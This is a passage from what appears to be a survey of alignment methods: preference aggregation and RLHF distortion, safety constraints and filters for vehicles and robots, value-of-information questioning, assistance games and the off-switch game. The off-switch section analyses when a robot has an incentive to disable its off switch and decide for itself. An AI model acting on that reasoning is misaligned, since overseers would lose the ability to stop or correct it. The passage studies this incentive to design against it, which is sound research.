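To maximise average utility, a company needs to know how much people care, but it usually collects only comparisons, such as which of two chatbot answers a person prefers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the resulting loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility of the policy that a method produces. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio for any population. In the taxi example, the ratio for majority choice is 7.6/5.6, or about 1.36. Adding 2 to every utility would change it to about 1.26, so Gölz and colleagues fix the scale by requiring all utilities to lie between 0 and 1.

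They also assume noisy choice, as inverse reinforcement learning does. With two options, the probability of choosing x over y is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

where a larger β means more consistent answers. This randomness is useful, because people make fewer mistakes when they care more. Suppose β is 2.2, or 0.1 per point on the taxi scale. Hurried passengers then choose middle over slow 69% of the time, while cautious passengers choose slow over middle only 55% of the time. Middle wins about 55% of the pooled comparisons with slow and 52% of those with fast, so the company can find the plan with the best average. If β is ten times as large, slow beats middle and the information about how much people care is largely gone.

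Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

however many people take part, if there are many options. This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. The proof constructs a population whose answers reveal nothing. With β = 5, suppose 2.5% of people value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every pooled comparison then comes out even, although the special answer is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other. No method can tell which answer it is.

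Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots, does worse than this bound. It fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons and trains the model to score highly on it while staying close to the original model. Without the requirement to stay close, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most of the order of β². With the requirement, distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve a popular answer that the original model almost never gives. The rewards for two other answers then depend mainly on how each does against the popular one, and RLHF may choose the worse of the two. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats in more than half of the pooled comparisons. It achieves the bound exactly, with or without the requirement to stay close. These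 are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less.

Asking people for numbers would show how much they care, but it would also reward exaggeration. If cautious passengers tripled their reported values, the slow plan would have the best average. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats this kind of strategic reporting as a central problem when groups' values conflict. One remedy is to pick a person at random and follow that person's wishes, so that nobody gains by lying. In the taxi example, this rule would choose the fast plan 40% of the time and the slow plan 60% of the time, for an average of 6.08, and would never choose the compromise. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss from this rule has no upper limit in the worst case, though it was limited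 in the four sets of human preferences studied.

### How pooling hides groups

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that a single reward function learned from people who disagree ranks options by Borda count if every pair of options is equally likely to come up. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins. With perfectly consistent passengers, the Borda counts are 0.4 for fast, 0.5 for middle and 0.6 for slow.

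One example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Poorer students need that information badly. Training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out, even though including it would give users higher average utility.

Distributional preference learning replaces the single reward for each option with a distribution of rewards. In its simplest version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and the predicted chance that someone prefers a to b is

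$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ shows that something missing from the data, such as who was answering, affects the option's value.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on chatbot comparisons in which raters had judged either which answer was more helpful or which was less harmful. The training data contained equal numbers of each kind, without labels to tell them apart. The model attributed 89% of the variation in reward to the answers themselves when trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone and 53% on the mixture, so the method detected the conflict. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A version of the new method that scored each answer by the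 1st percentile of its reward distribution did so 13.4% of the time, but was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66.2% against 68.2%).

The hidden difference in this test was between two instructions, not two groups of people. Scoring answers by the bottom of the distribution penalises any that divide opinion, which could include answers with information about the Pell Grant. A company can use the method to detect that people disagree, but not to identify the groups or decide between them.

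### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look for the groups and then protect whichever is worst off. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices. It refits each model to its users and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains one policy to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_g]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

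where r_g is the reward function of group g, and KL measures how far the policy π has moved from the original model π₀. At each step, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy in that group's favour.

In the main experiment, the language model GPT-4 simulated users with different preferences. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the users' choices, and how often GPT-4 judged the trained chatbot's answers to be better than the original model's.

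| Training | Choices predicted, group A | Choices predicted, group B | Wins, group A | Wins, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, A:B = 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

When group B was in the minority, the single reward model predicted its choices less accurately than chance, and the trained chatbot served it worse than the original model did. MaxMin served both groups well. The fairest comparison is with the first row, because Chakraborty and colleagues fitted the separate reward models to equal numbers of users from each group. In that row, the gain was 1.5 points for group A and 8 for group B, measured on only 50 test questions.

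Protecting group B left group A almost no worse off here because one chatbot could please both. The same was true in a smaller experiment, where 80% of users wanted positive film reviews, 20% wanted short ones, and MaxMin produced reviews that were both. But no single plan satisfies both groups of taxi passengers.

A system that knows which groups a user belongs to can avoid some of the conflict. If a taxi knew each passenger's type, it could give everyone their favourite plan and raise the average from 7.6 to 11.6, though passengers sharing a ride would still need a single plan. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend this to overlapping groups, such as older people and coffee experts. Their method learns a mix of options for each group and gives each user a blend of their groups' mixes. With enough data, the best possible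 distortion bound for a whole population then holds for every group at once, even if each user makes only one comparison.

Brodkey and colleagues tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-served of six groups averaged 1.08, compared with 1.12 for choosing coffees at random and 1.28 for Nash learning, which served everyone the same mix. Nash learning raised average satisfaction but left some groups worse off than random choice did.

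### The average or the worst-off?

The best argument for the average is that protecting the worst-off can hurt everyone. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay, argues that an AI system using any rule other than a weighted sum may make a choice that is bad for everyone in the population. Suppose a robot can spend the afternoon helping Alice, which is worth 10 to her and nothing to Bob, or helping Bob, which is worth 10 to him and nothing to her. It can also divide its time, which is worth only 4 to each because switching is inefficient. Both would prefer a coin toss, which is worth 5 to each on average. A planner that scores each outcome by its worst-off person gives the coin toss 0 and divides the robot's time. A planner that looks at the worst-off person's average chooses the coin toss, but if it applies the same rule again after Alice wins, it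 divides the time after all.

Maximin also ignores how many passengers are of each type. Even if 99% of them are hurried, it chooses the slow plan over the other two. The average is then about 5, when the fast plan would give nearly 20. Someone who did not yet know which type of passenger she was would have good reason to object.

The case for protecting the worst-off group is strongest when the same people lose every time. A cautious passenger who rides daily under a policy made for hurried passengers loses on every trip and gets nothing in return, and she cannot go elsewhere if every taxi uses that policy. The average is also only as reliable as the company's estimate of how much each group cares, which comparisons may not reveal. Protecting every group limits the damage from a bad estimate.

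However, RLHF does not maximise average utility, so evidence that it neglects minorities is not evidence against maximising the average. In the Pell Grant example, maximising average utility protects the poorer students, while pooling the comparisons harms them. Chakraborty and colleagues compared MaxMin with a single reward model, so their results do not show that MaxMin is better than maximising the true average.

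A designer can also choose something in between. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses a standard family of rules that add up

$$\frac{u^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

over all users, where γ measures aversion to inequality. At γ = 0 this is the ordinary sum, at γ = 1 it amounts to multiplying everyone's utilities together, and as γ grows it approaches maximin. The fast plan's negative value rules it out for most values of γ. Between the other two, the company would choose the middle plan until γ is almost 2 and the slow plan after that.

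A minimum value for every group is easier to explain than γ. The table shows the highest average value the taxi company can achieve under three different minimums if it can choose between plans at random for each ride.

| Floor | Plans used | Hurried | Cautious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | middle | 13 | 4 | 7.6 |
| 5 | half middle, half slow | 9 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 5.8 | 10% middle, 90% slow | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

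The last row is the maximin solution, which has the highest floor the company can guarantee. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, in their model, imposing a floor is the same as maximising a weighted sum with extra weight on those who would otherwise fall below it. For example, a floor of 5 is equivalent to raising the cautious passengers' share of the weight from 60% to 80%.

They also estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Maximising the average and RLHF each left some of these people worse off than if the chatbot had chosen between answers at random. Setting a floor for each person prevented this but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more. The drop came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet.

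## Fourth view: set safety limits that no preference can move

The simulated care robot in the first view took patients who were in a hurry through riskier corridors, because it added up danger the same way it added up distance. Supporters of the fourth view object to trading safety for speed. They make safety a constraint that every plan must satisfy, and use preferences only to choose among the plans that remain. Even if the system misjudges what someone wants, it stays within the safety limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) divides the work of a self-driving car in this way. Fixed rules keep the car in the correct lane and within the speed limit and stop it at red lights, while a learning algorithm finds out how the driver weighs a quick trip against a smooth one.

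### Constrained planning

A constrained Markov decision process gives each action a safety cost C as well as a reward R. The planner solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t C_t\Big]\le d$$

where d is the limit. If C is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a crash ends the trip, the expected total cost is the probability of a crash. The limit adds only one line to the linear program in the second view, so the problem is hardly any harder to solve.

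Suppose the fast, middle and slow plans lead to a crash on 6, 3 and 1 trips in a million, and the limit is 4. The cautious passenger gets the slow plan, which she prefers anyway. The hurried passenger, who values the plans at 20, 13 and 5, gets the middle one. If the planner can choose at random, it will give him the fast plan on a third of his trips, which raises his average risk to 4. A designer who wants every trip to stay below 4 has to forbid the fast plan.

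For this passenger, a penalty for danger would have a similar effect. With a penalty of 7/3 points for each crash per million trips, the fast and middle plans both score 6. But a passenger who valued the fast plan at 40 would take it every time despite the penalty. Under the limit, he would get it on 60% of his trips and the slow plan on the rest, so his average risk would still be 4 crashes per million trips.

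A chance constraint limits the probability of breaking a rule. For example, a car may have to leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres of space on at least 90% of passes. If X is the shortfall, 1.5 minus the space left in metres, this is the same as requiring the 10% value at risk of X to be at most zero. Akella and colleagues note that requiring the average of X over the worst 10% of passes to be at most zero is stricter and guarantees that the chance constraint holds. Suppose the car leaves 2 metres on 95% of passes and half a metre on the rest. It satisfies the chance constraint, and would do so even if the bad passes were collisions. But the average of X over the worst 10% of passes is (0.05 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.5)/0.10 = 0.25 metres, so the car fails the stricter test.

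### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action just before the system carries it out, so it can work with any planner, including a learned one that nobody fully understands. The filter has to account for an action's later effects as well as its immediate ones. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a car approaching a traffic jam at speed. Accelerating causes no collision at first, but moments later the car may be unable to stop in time.

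*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains a common way to build such a filter. The designer chooses a function h of the state x that is zero or positive inside a safe set and negative outside it. The system is safe if it never leaves the set once it is inside. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let d now be the gap in metres, v the speed in metres per second, and 5 metres per second squared the braking rate. The stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5), so

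$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{10}$$

At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop, so h is zero when the gap is 40 metres. The gap alone would be a poor choice for h, because a car travelling at this speed 10 metres from the obstacle would count as safe even though it could no longer stop in time.

The filter permits an action u if it satisfies the control barrier condition

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))$$

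where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and at the boundary it may not shrink at all. Ames and colleagues prove that a system that always meets this condition stays in the safe set. An older version required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which would make the car brake at full force however far away the obstacle was.

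In the example, u is the car's acceleration. The gap shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance changes at rate vu/5, so ḣ = −v − vu/5. With α(h) = κh, where κ is a positive constant, the condition becomes

$$u\ \le\ 5\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v}-1\right)$$

The table shows the highest acceleration the filter allows at 20 metres per second, for two values of κ.

| Gap (m) | h (m) | κ = 0.5 per second | κ = 1 per second |
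|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | +2.5 | +10 |
| 80 | 40 | 0 | +5 |
| 60 | 20 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | −3.75 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The filter then makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition:

$$\min_u\ (u-u_{\text{requested}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$$

Here the car applies the lower of the requested acceleration and the limit. At 60 metres with κ = 0.5, a hurried passenger's planner might request +1, but the car would apply −2.5. A cautious passenger's planner might request −3, and the car would apply it. The hurried passenger can change the requested speed but not the limit. Because both columns end at the same 40 metres, either passenger could also choose κ, which determines whether the car brakes early and gently or late and hard.

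The calculation so far assumes that the brakes work instantly. If the car needs half a second to react, it covers another 10 metres at 20 metres per second, so h becomes d − 0.5v − v²/10 and the safe gap grows to 50 metres.

Finding a suitable h is much harder for a machine with many moving parts and limited power. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. The software repeatedly simulates the manoeuvre from the present state. If the aircraft would stay within its limits throughout and end in a condition known to be safe, the present state is safe too. The software then blends the pilot's command with the backup, giving the backup more influence as the safety margin shrinks. Singletary and colleagues tested it on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on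 altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within the limits every time, even when the pilot tried to break them. The tests show that a filter can control a fast, complex machine, but limits on altitude and g-force are much easier to define than safe behaviour in traffic.

### Reachability and shielding

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the safe set instead of asking a designer to guess it. It treats safety as a game in which the system tries to stay out of a forbidden region while a disturbance, such as wind or poor grip, tries to push it in. The value of each state is the smallest margin the system would ever have if both sides played perfectly:

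$$V(s)=\max_{\text{system}}\ \min_{\text{disturbance}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

where ℓ is the distance from the forbidden region. States with a negative value are lost whatever the system does. In the braking example without disturbances, V is the same as h. If poor grip can reduce braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 67 metres instead of 40. The drawback is the computation, which usually grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state.

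Shielding applies the same idea to systems with a finite list of states and rules written in logic. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield is computed by solving a game against the worst possible flows. It prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. Within these limits, a learning algorithm can look for the cheapest way to heat the water.

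A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation under the assumed behaviour of the environment. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, the proof would not apply.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Other people are harder to bound than a water pipe. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing to guarantee that its neighbours will not hit it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, not one that is never in an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from the car-technology company Mobileye. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into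 five rules:

1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on having priority if others fail to yield.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would lead to a different one.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during that time and must then brake at a rate of at least b_r. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_f. The safe distance is

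$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

With no response time and a stationary car in front, this gives the 40 metres from before. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must, once its response time is over, brake at b_r or harder until it stops or the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction, from one safe moment to the next, that a rear car that does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than b_f and does not reverse. If everyone followed all the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses theorem-proving software to check the proof for motion along the road.

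Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a proof of safety because testing alone would take too long. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the testing would have to be repeated after any change to the software.

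The model depends on what counts as reasonable behaviour. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the rear car responds in half a second, accelerates by at most 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 5. If the front car can brake at no more than 6, the safe distance is 21 metres. If it can brake at 8, the distance is 29 metres. If it could stop instantly, the distance would be 54 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that treating every car in front as stationary would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They argue that regulators should set the values the model assumes.

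### Rulebooks

When a system cannot satisfy a constraint, the constraint gives it no way to choose among the remaining plans. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) replaces constraints with ranked rules, each with a score for how badly an outcome violates it. The score might be the number of seconds spent above the limit for a speed rule, or the energy of an impact on human bodies for a harm rule. When the rules are in a strict order, the system compares plans on the highest rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. For example, a car that ranks avoiding collisions above lane rules, and lane rules above travel time, will cross a double line to avoid hitting an obstacle but not to save time.

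The ranking of rules can be partial, leaving some choices to each manufacturer or country. Censi and colleagues tested two orders for a car passing a parked vehicle. The car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance ranked above lane-keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed closer when the order was reversed. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

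In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres away and the car could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more time to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane. This reduced the company's liability, but the car hit a vehicle coming the wrong way, and did so at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues conclude that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set such priorities after public debate.

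A strict ranking also needs thresholds. If the top rule were to minimize the probability of injuring someone, staying parked would rank above every trip, because no amount of progress could make up for even the smallest extra risk. So the rule has to treat risks below some level as zero, just as the clearance rule gives no credit for distance beyond a set minimum.

### Choosing a limit

Every method in this section requires someone to choose a number: d in a constrained process, the permitted probability in a chance constraint, the assumed grip in a reachability calculation, and b_f in RSS. Each choice reflects an attitude to risk. An engineer who assumes braking of 5 metres per second squared requires a stopping distance of 40 metres, and one who assumes 3, in case the road is wet, requires 67. The second engineer is more cautious, and that choice applies to every passenger.

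The fourth view therefore moves part of the decision about risk from the passenger to an engineer or a regulator. This is easiest to defend when other people share the danger, or when the mistake is one that nobody would knowingly accept. People can also inspect and debate a published limit much more easily than a weight in a learned reward function.

A limit doesn't make the planner any safer than the limit requires. The hurried passenger's car uses the whole allowance of 4 crashes per million trips, so the maximum becomes his actual risk. A cautious passenger can still ask for more safety, but only if the planner also weighs passengers' preferences about danger when choosing among plans that meet the limit.

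Standards of safe driving also vary from place to place. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and that this distinction depends on what a society accepts. Limits that suit one city could block traffic or alarm people in another.

### Limits that users can add

Some limits are personal, such as keeping a cleaning robot off an expensive rug that looks like ordinary floor to its sensors. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a way for people to add such limits in plain language. A vision-language model, which connects words with images, finds the object in the camera image and draws a box around it. The robot then adds that part of the floor to its forbidden region and updates its reachability calculation, starting from the previous solution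 to save time.

Santos and colleagues tested this in two simulated homes and on a real robot that had to avoid an area marked off with caution tape. In all three tests, only the robot with the language-informed filter avoided both the physical obstacles and the area the user had named. A planner that received the same instruction as a heavy penalty, without a filter, failed each time. These results support using constraints, but there were few tests, and the planner, unlike the filter, made no allowance for disturbances. The real robot took 26 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 18 for one that ignored the tape.

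The size of the marked area depended on the user's wording. When the user said "floormat and weights", the robot marked an area 0.83 times the size of the true one. When the user said "exercise station", the area was about four times too large and took up most of the room. The update also took about three seconds in one test, and a robot that received the instruction too late could not completely avoid the area. In this system a new instruction can only enlarge the forbidden region, so users can tighten the built-in limits but not loosen them.

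*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the probability of staying safe. Its barrier filter adds a margin based on its past errors in predicting pedestrians, and widens the margin when people's movements are hard to predict. The method reduced collisions in navigation tests. But the chosen probability applies to each time step, not to the whole trip. If a robot makes ten decisions a second and has an independent 1% chance of a violation at each, its chance of getting through a minute without one is about 0.2%, while a user who chose "99% safe" would probably expect it to be much higher.

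### Filters for AI that interacts with people

Software agents can have fixed limits too. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that specify an agent's goals separately from its constraints and its budget, and check each action before the agent carries it out. A travel-booking agent built this way could look for the flight its user likes best but could not spend more than a set amount.

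Bajcsy and Fisac want to extend safety filters to chatbots and other AI systems whose actions affect people through conversation. They distinguish values, which the system should promote as well as it can, from needs, which it must never violate. In their example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to put a bowl in the microwave does no immediate harm, but the child may choose a metal one. A filter should predict this and change the instruction to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

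Their filter has a fallback policy designed only for safety, a monitor that predicts whether the fallback could still prevent harm after a proposed action, and a rule for replacing actions that fail this check. They prove that if the fallback can keep the conversation safe at the start, the filter will keep it safe whatever the main system proposes, as long as the person behaves within a predicted range. RSS relies on a similar condition when it assumes a limit on braking, but there are no known equations of motion for a conversation, so the filter has to learn both the range and the signs of harm. Bajcsy and Fisac expect it to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

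They list four sources of needs: rules set by society and built in by designers, common sense, what a user says (such as "I have a severe allergy"), and what the system infers from a user's behaviour. The last source has the same problem as the first view, since the system may infer a need the person does not have or miss one they do have.

People can also disagree about whether something is a need or a value. Bajcsy and Fisac count avoiding financial ruin as a common-sense need. A filter that enforced it would have stopped the adviser in the first view from betting a cautious client's retirement savings. It would also block the same bet for an investor who understood it, wanted to make it and was prepared to lose everything.

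## Fifth view: ask when unsure

According to the fifth view, a system that is unsure what someone wants should seek more information, or leave the decision to that person, before it commits to a plan. For example, a safety filter that blocks an investor's all-or-nothing bet could instead ask whether she understands the bet and still wants to make it. Questions take time and attention, so the system also has to work out which ones are worth asking.

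### The value of one question

Consider again the new passenger, who is equally likely to be hurried or cautious. A hurried user values the fast, middle and slow plans at 20, 13 and 5, and a cautious one at −2, 4 and 6. Without asking, the car's best choice on average is the fast plan, worth 9. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it can give either user their favourite plan, which is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 6 = 13 on average. The question is worth 4 points, so the car should ask if the interruption costs less than that. In general,

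$$\text{value of asking}=\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_\pi\mathbb{E}[V(\pi,R)\mid o]\Big]-\max_\pi\mathbb{E}[V(\pi,R)]$$

where o is the answer, π is a plan and V(π, R) is its value under reward function R. Before costs, the result is never negative, because the car can always ignore the answer.

If the passenger gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, the value of asking falls from 4 to 1.7. If the car is already 90% sure that she is hurried, even a truthful answer is worth only 0.8. A more cautious planner does not necessarily ask more. For a maximin planner, the answer raises the worst case only from 5 to 6, so the question is worth 1.

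Many systems ask whenever their uncertainty is high. For example, the planner in *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018) consults an expert when the entropy of its next choice exceeds a threshold. But a system can be very uncertain about something that has little effect on its plan. A car may be very uncertain about what music its passenger likes, but the answer would not change the route.

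*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) applies the calculation to language models. Its assistant lists several things the user might mean, simulates the answer to a question under each, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In tests with simulated users and household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

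The assistant also considers whether the user could correct its choice afterwards. Suppose being asked a question lowers every passenger's score by 1 point. Asking first then gives an average of 13 − 1 = 12. If the car instead sets off on the fast plan, and a cautious passenger can switch it to the slow one for a loss of 1 point, the average is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5. Acting first is better here because only half the passengers have to speak up. Acting first would be worse when booking a non-refundable flight, because the user couldn't get the money back if the booking was wrong.

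### Assistance games

People also reveal what they want without being asked, and they may change their behaviour to make it clearer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has a reason to learn it and the human has a reason to teach it.

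In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that started out treating every θ as equally likely, and assumed she was choosing as she would alone, would then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that understands this as a sign that she values the two about equally will make 50 of each, worth 50.

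A robot that misses such hints can be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a human and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point the shape the human wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape could take one at the side or on top. If she places a block at the side, a robot that assumes she is working alone updates its probability b for her shape to at most

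$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

It rises only from 25% to 40%, so the robot completes the wrong shape. Placing a block on top would spoil her shape anyway. A robot that expects her to choose moves partly as signals can identify her shape from the block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in a single step for one class of games.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a small assistance game to ask when a robot has reason to let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. Switching off is worth 0, and acting is worth U, which the person knows and the robot does not. The robot's incentive to wait is

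$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead.

Suppose the car proposes the fast plan, which is equally likely to be worth 20 or −2, and the passenger can cancel the trip. Acting at once is worth 9. If she always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10, so Δ is 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person to decide is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

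If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 10 − 11e, and the car does better to ignore her once e exceeds about 9%. If the car is 95% sure that she is hurried, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. If it is certain, it has a reason not to wait whenever she might make a mistake. A robot that is too confident about what people want therefore has a reason to disable its off switch.

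For a normally distributed U with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π′ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The paper's example is a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows it should get there safely, and the toddler's decisions carry almost no information, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

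Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because such a robot would be of little use. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that the robot's starting probabilities are unlikely to be common knowledge in practice, and that real exchanges may take more than one step.

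In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) identify a problem with questions that force a choice. A person who cannot compare two options may answer differently each time she is asked to choose between them. The robot will treat this inconsistency as irrationality, which gives it less reason to defer to her. The paper recommends letting people answer that they cannot choose.

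### Larger assistance games

Early assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, based on what the human has done so far. The assistant uses these predictions to search for good moves. An assistant trained with a standard learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and earned a penalty.

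With a simulated human, the new assistant built about 26% of each house and cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% and saved only four actions. Real participants rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. The new assistant never asked a question in words, but it learned from corrections. When a participant removed a block or two from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks.

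Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in the same way, with one language model playing a user whose task is hidden from the assistant and another judging whether the assistant completed it. Researchers have begun to do this. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training in which only the simulated user and the judge can see the user's intent. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains a small model against both patient and impatient simulated users. Such training can teach a model when to ask, but only if the simulated users react much as real ones would.

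The theory also has limits. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods with a guarantee for a human and an assistant who learn to work together over many rounds. In the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

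### Conformal prediction

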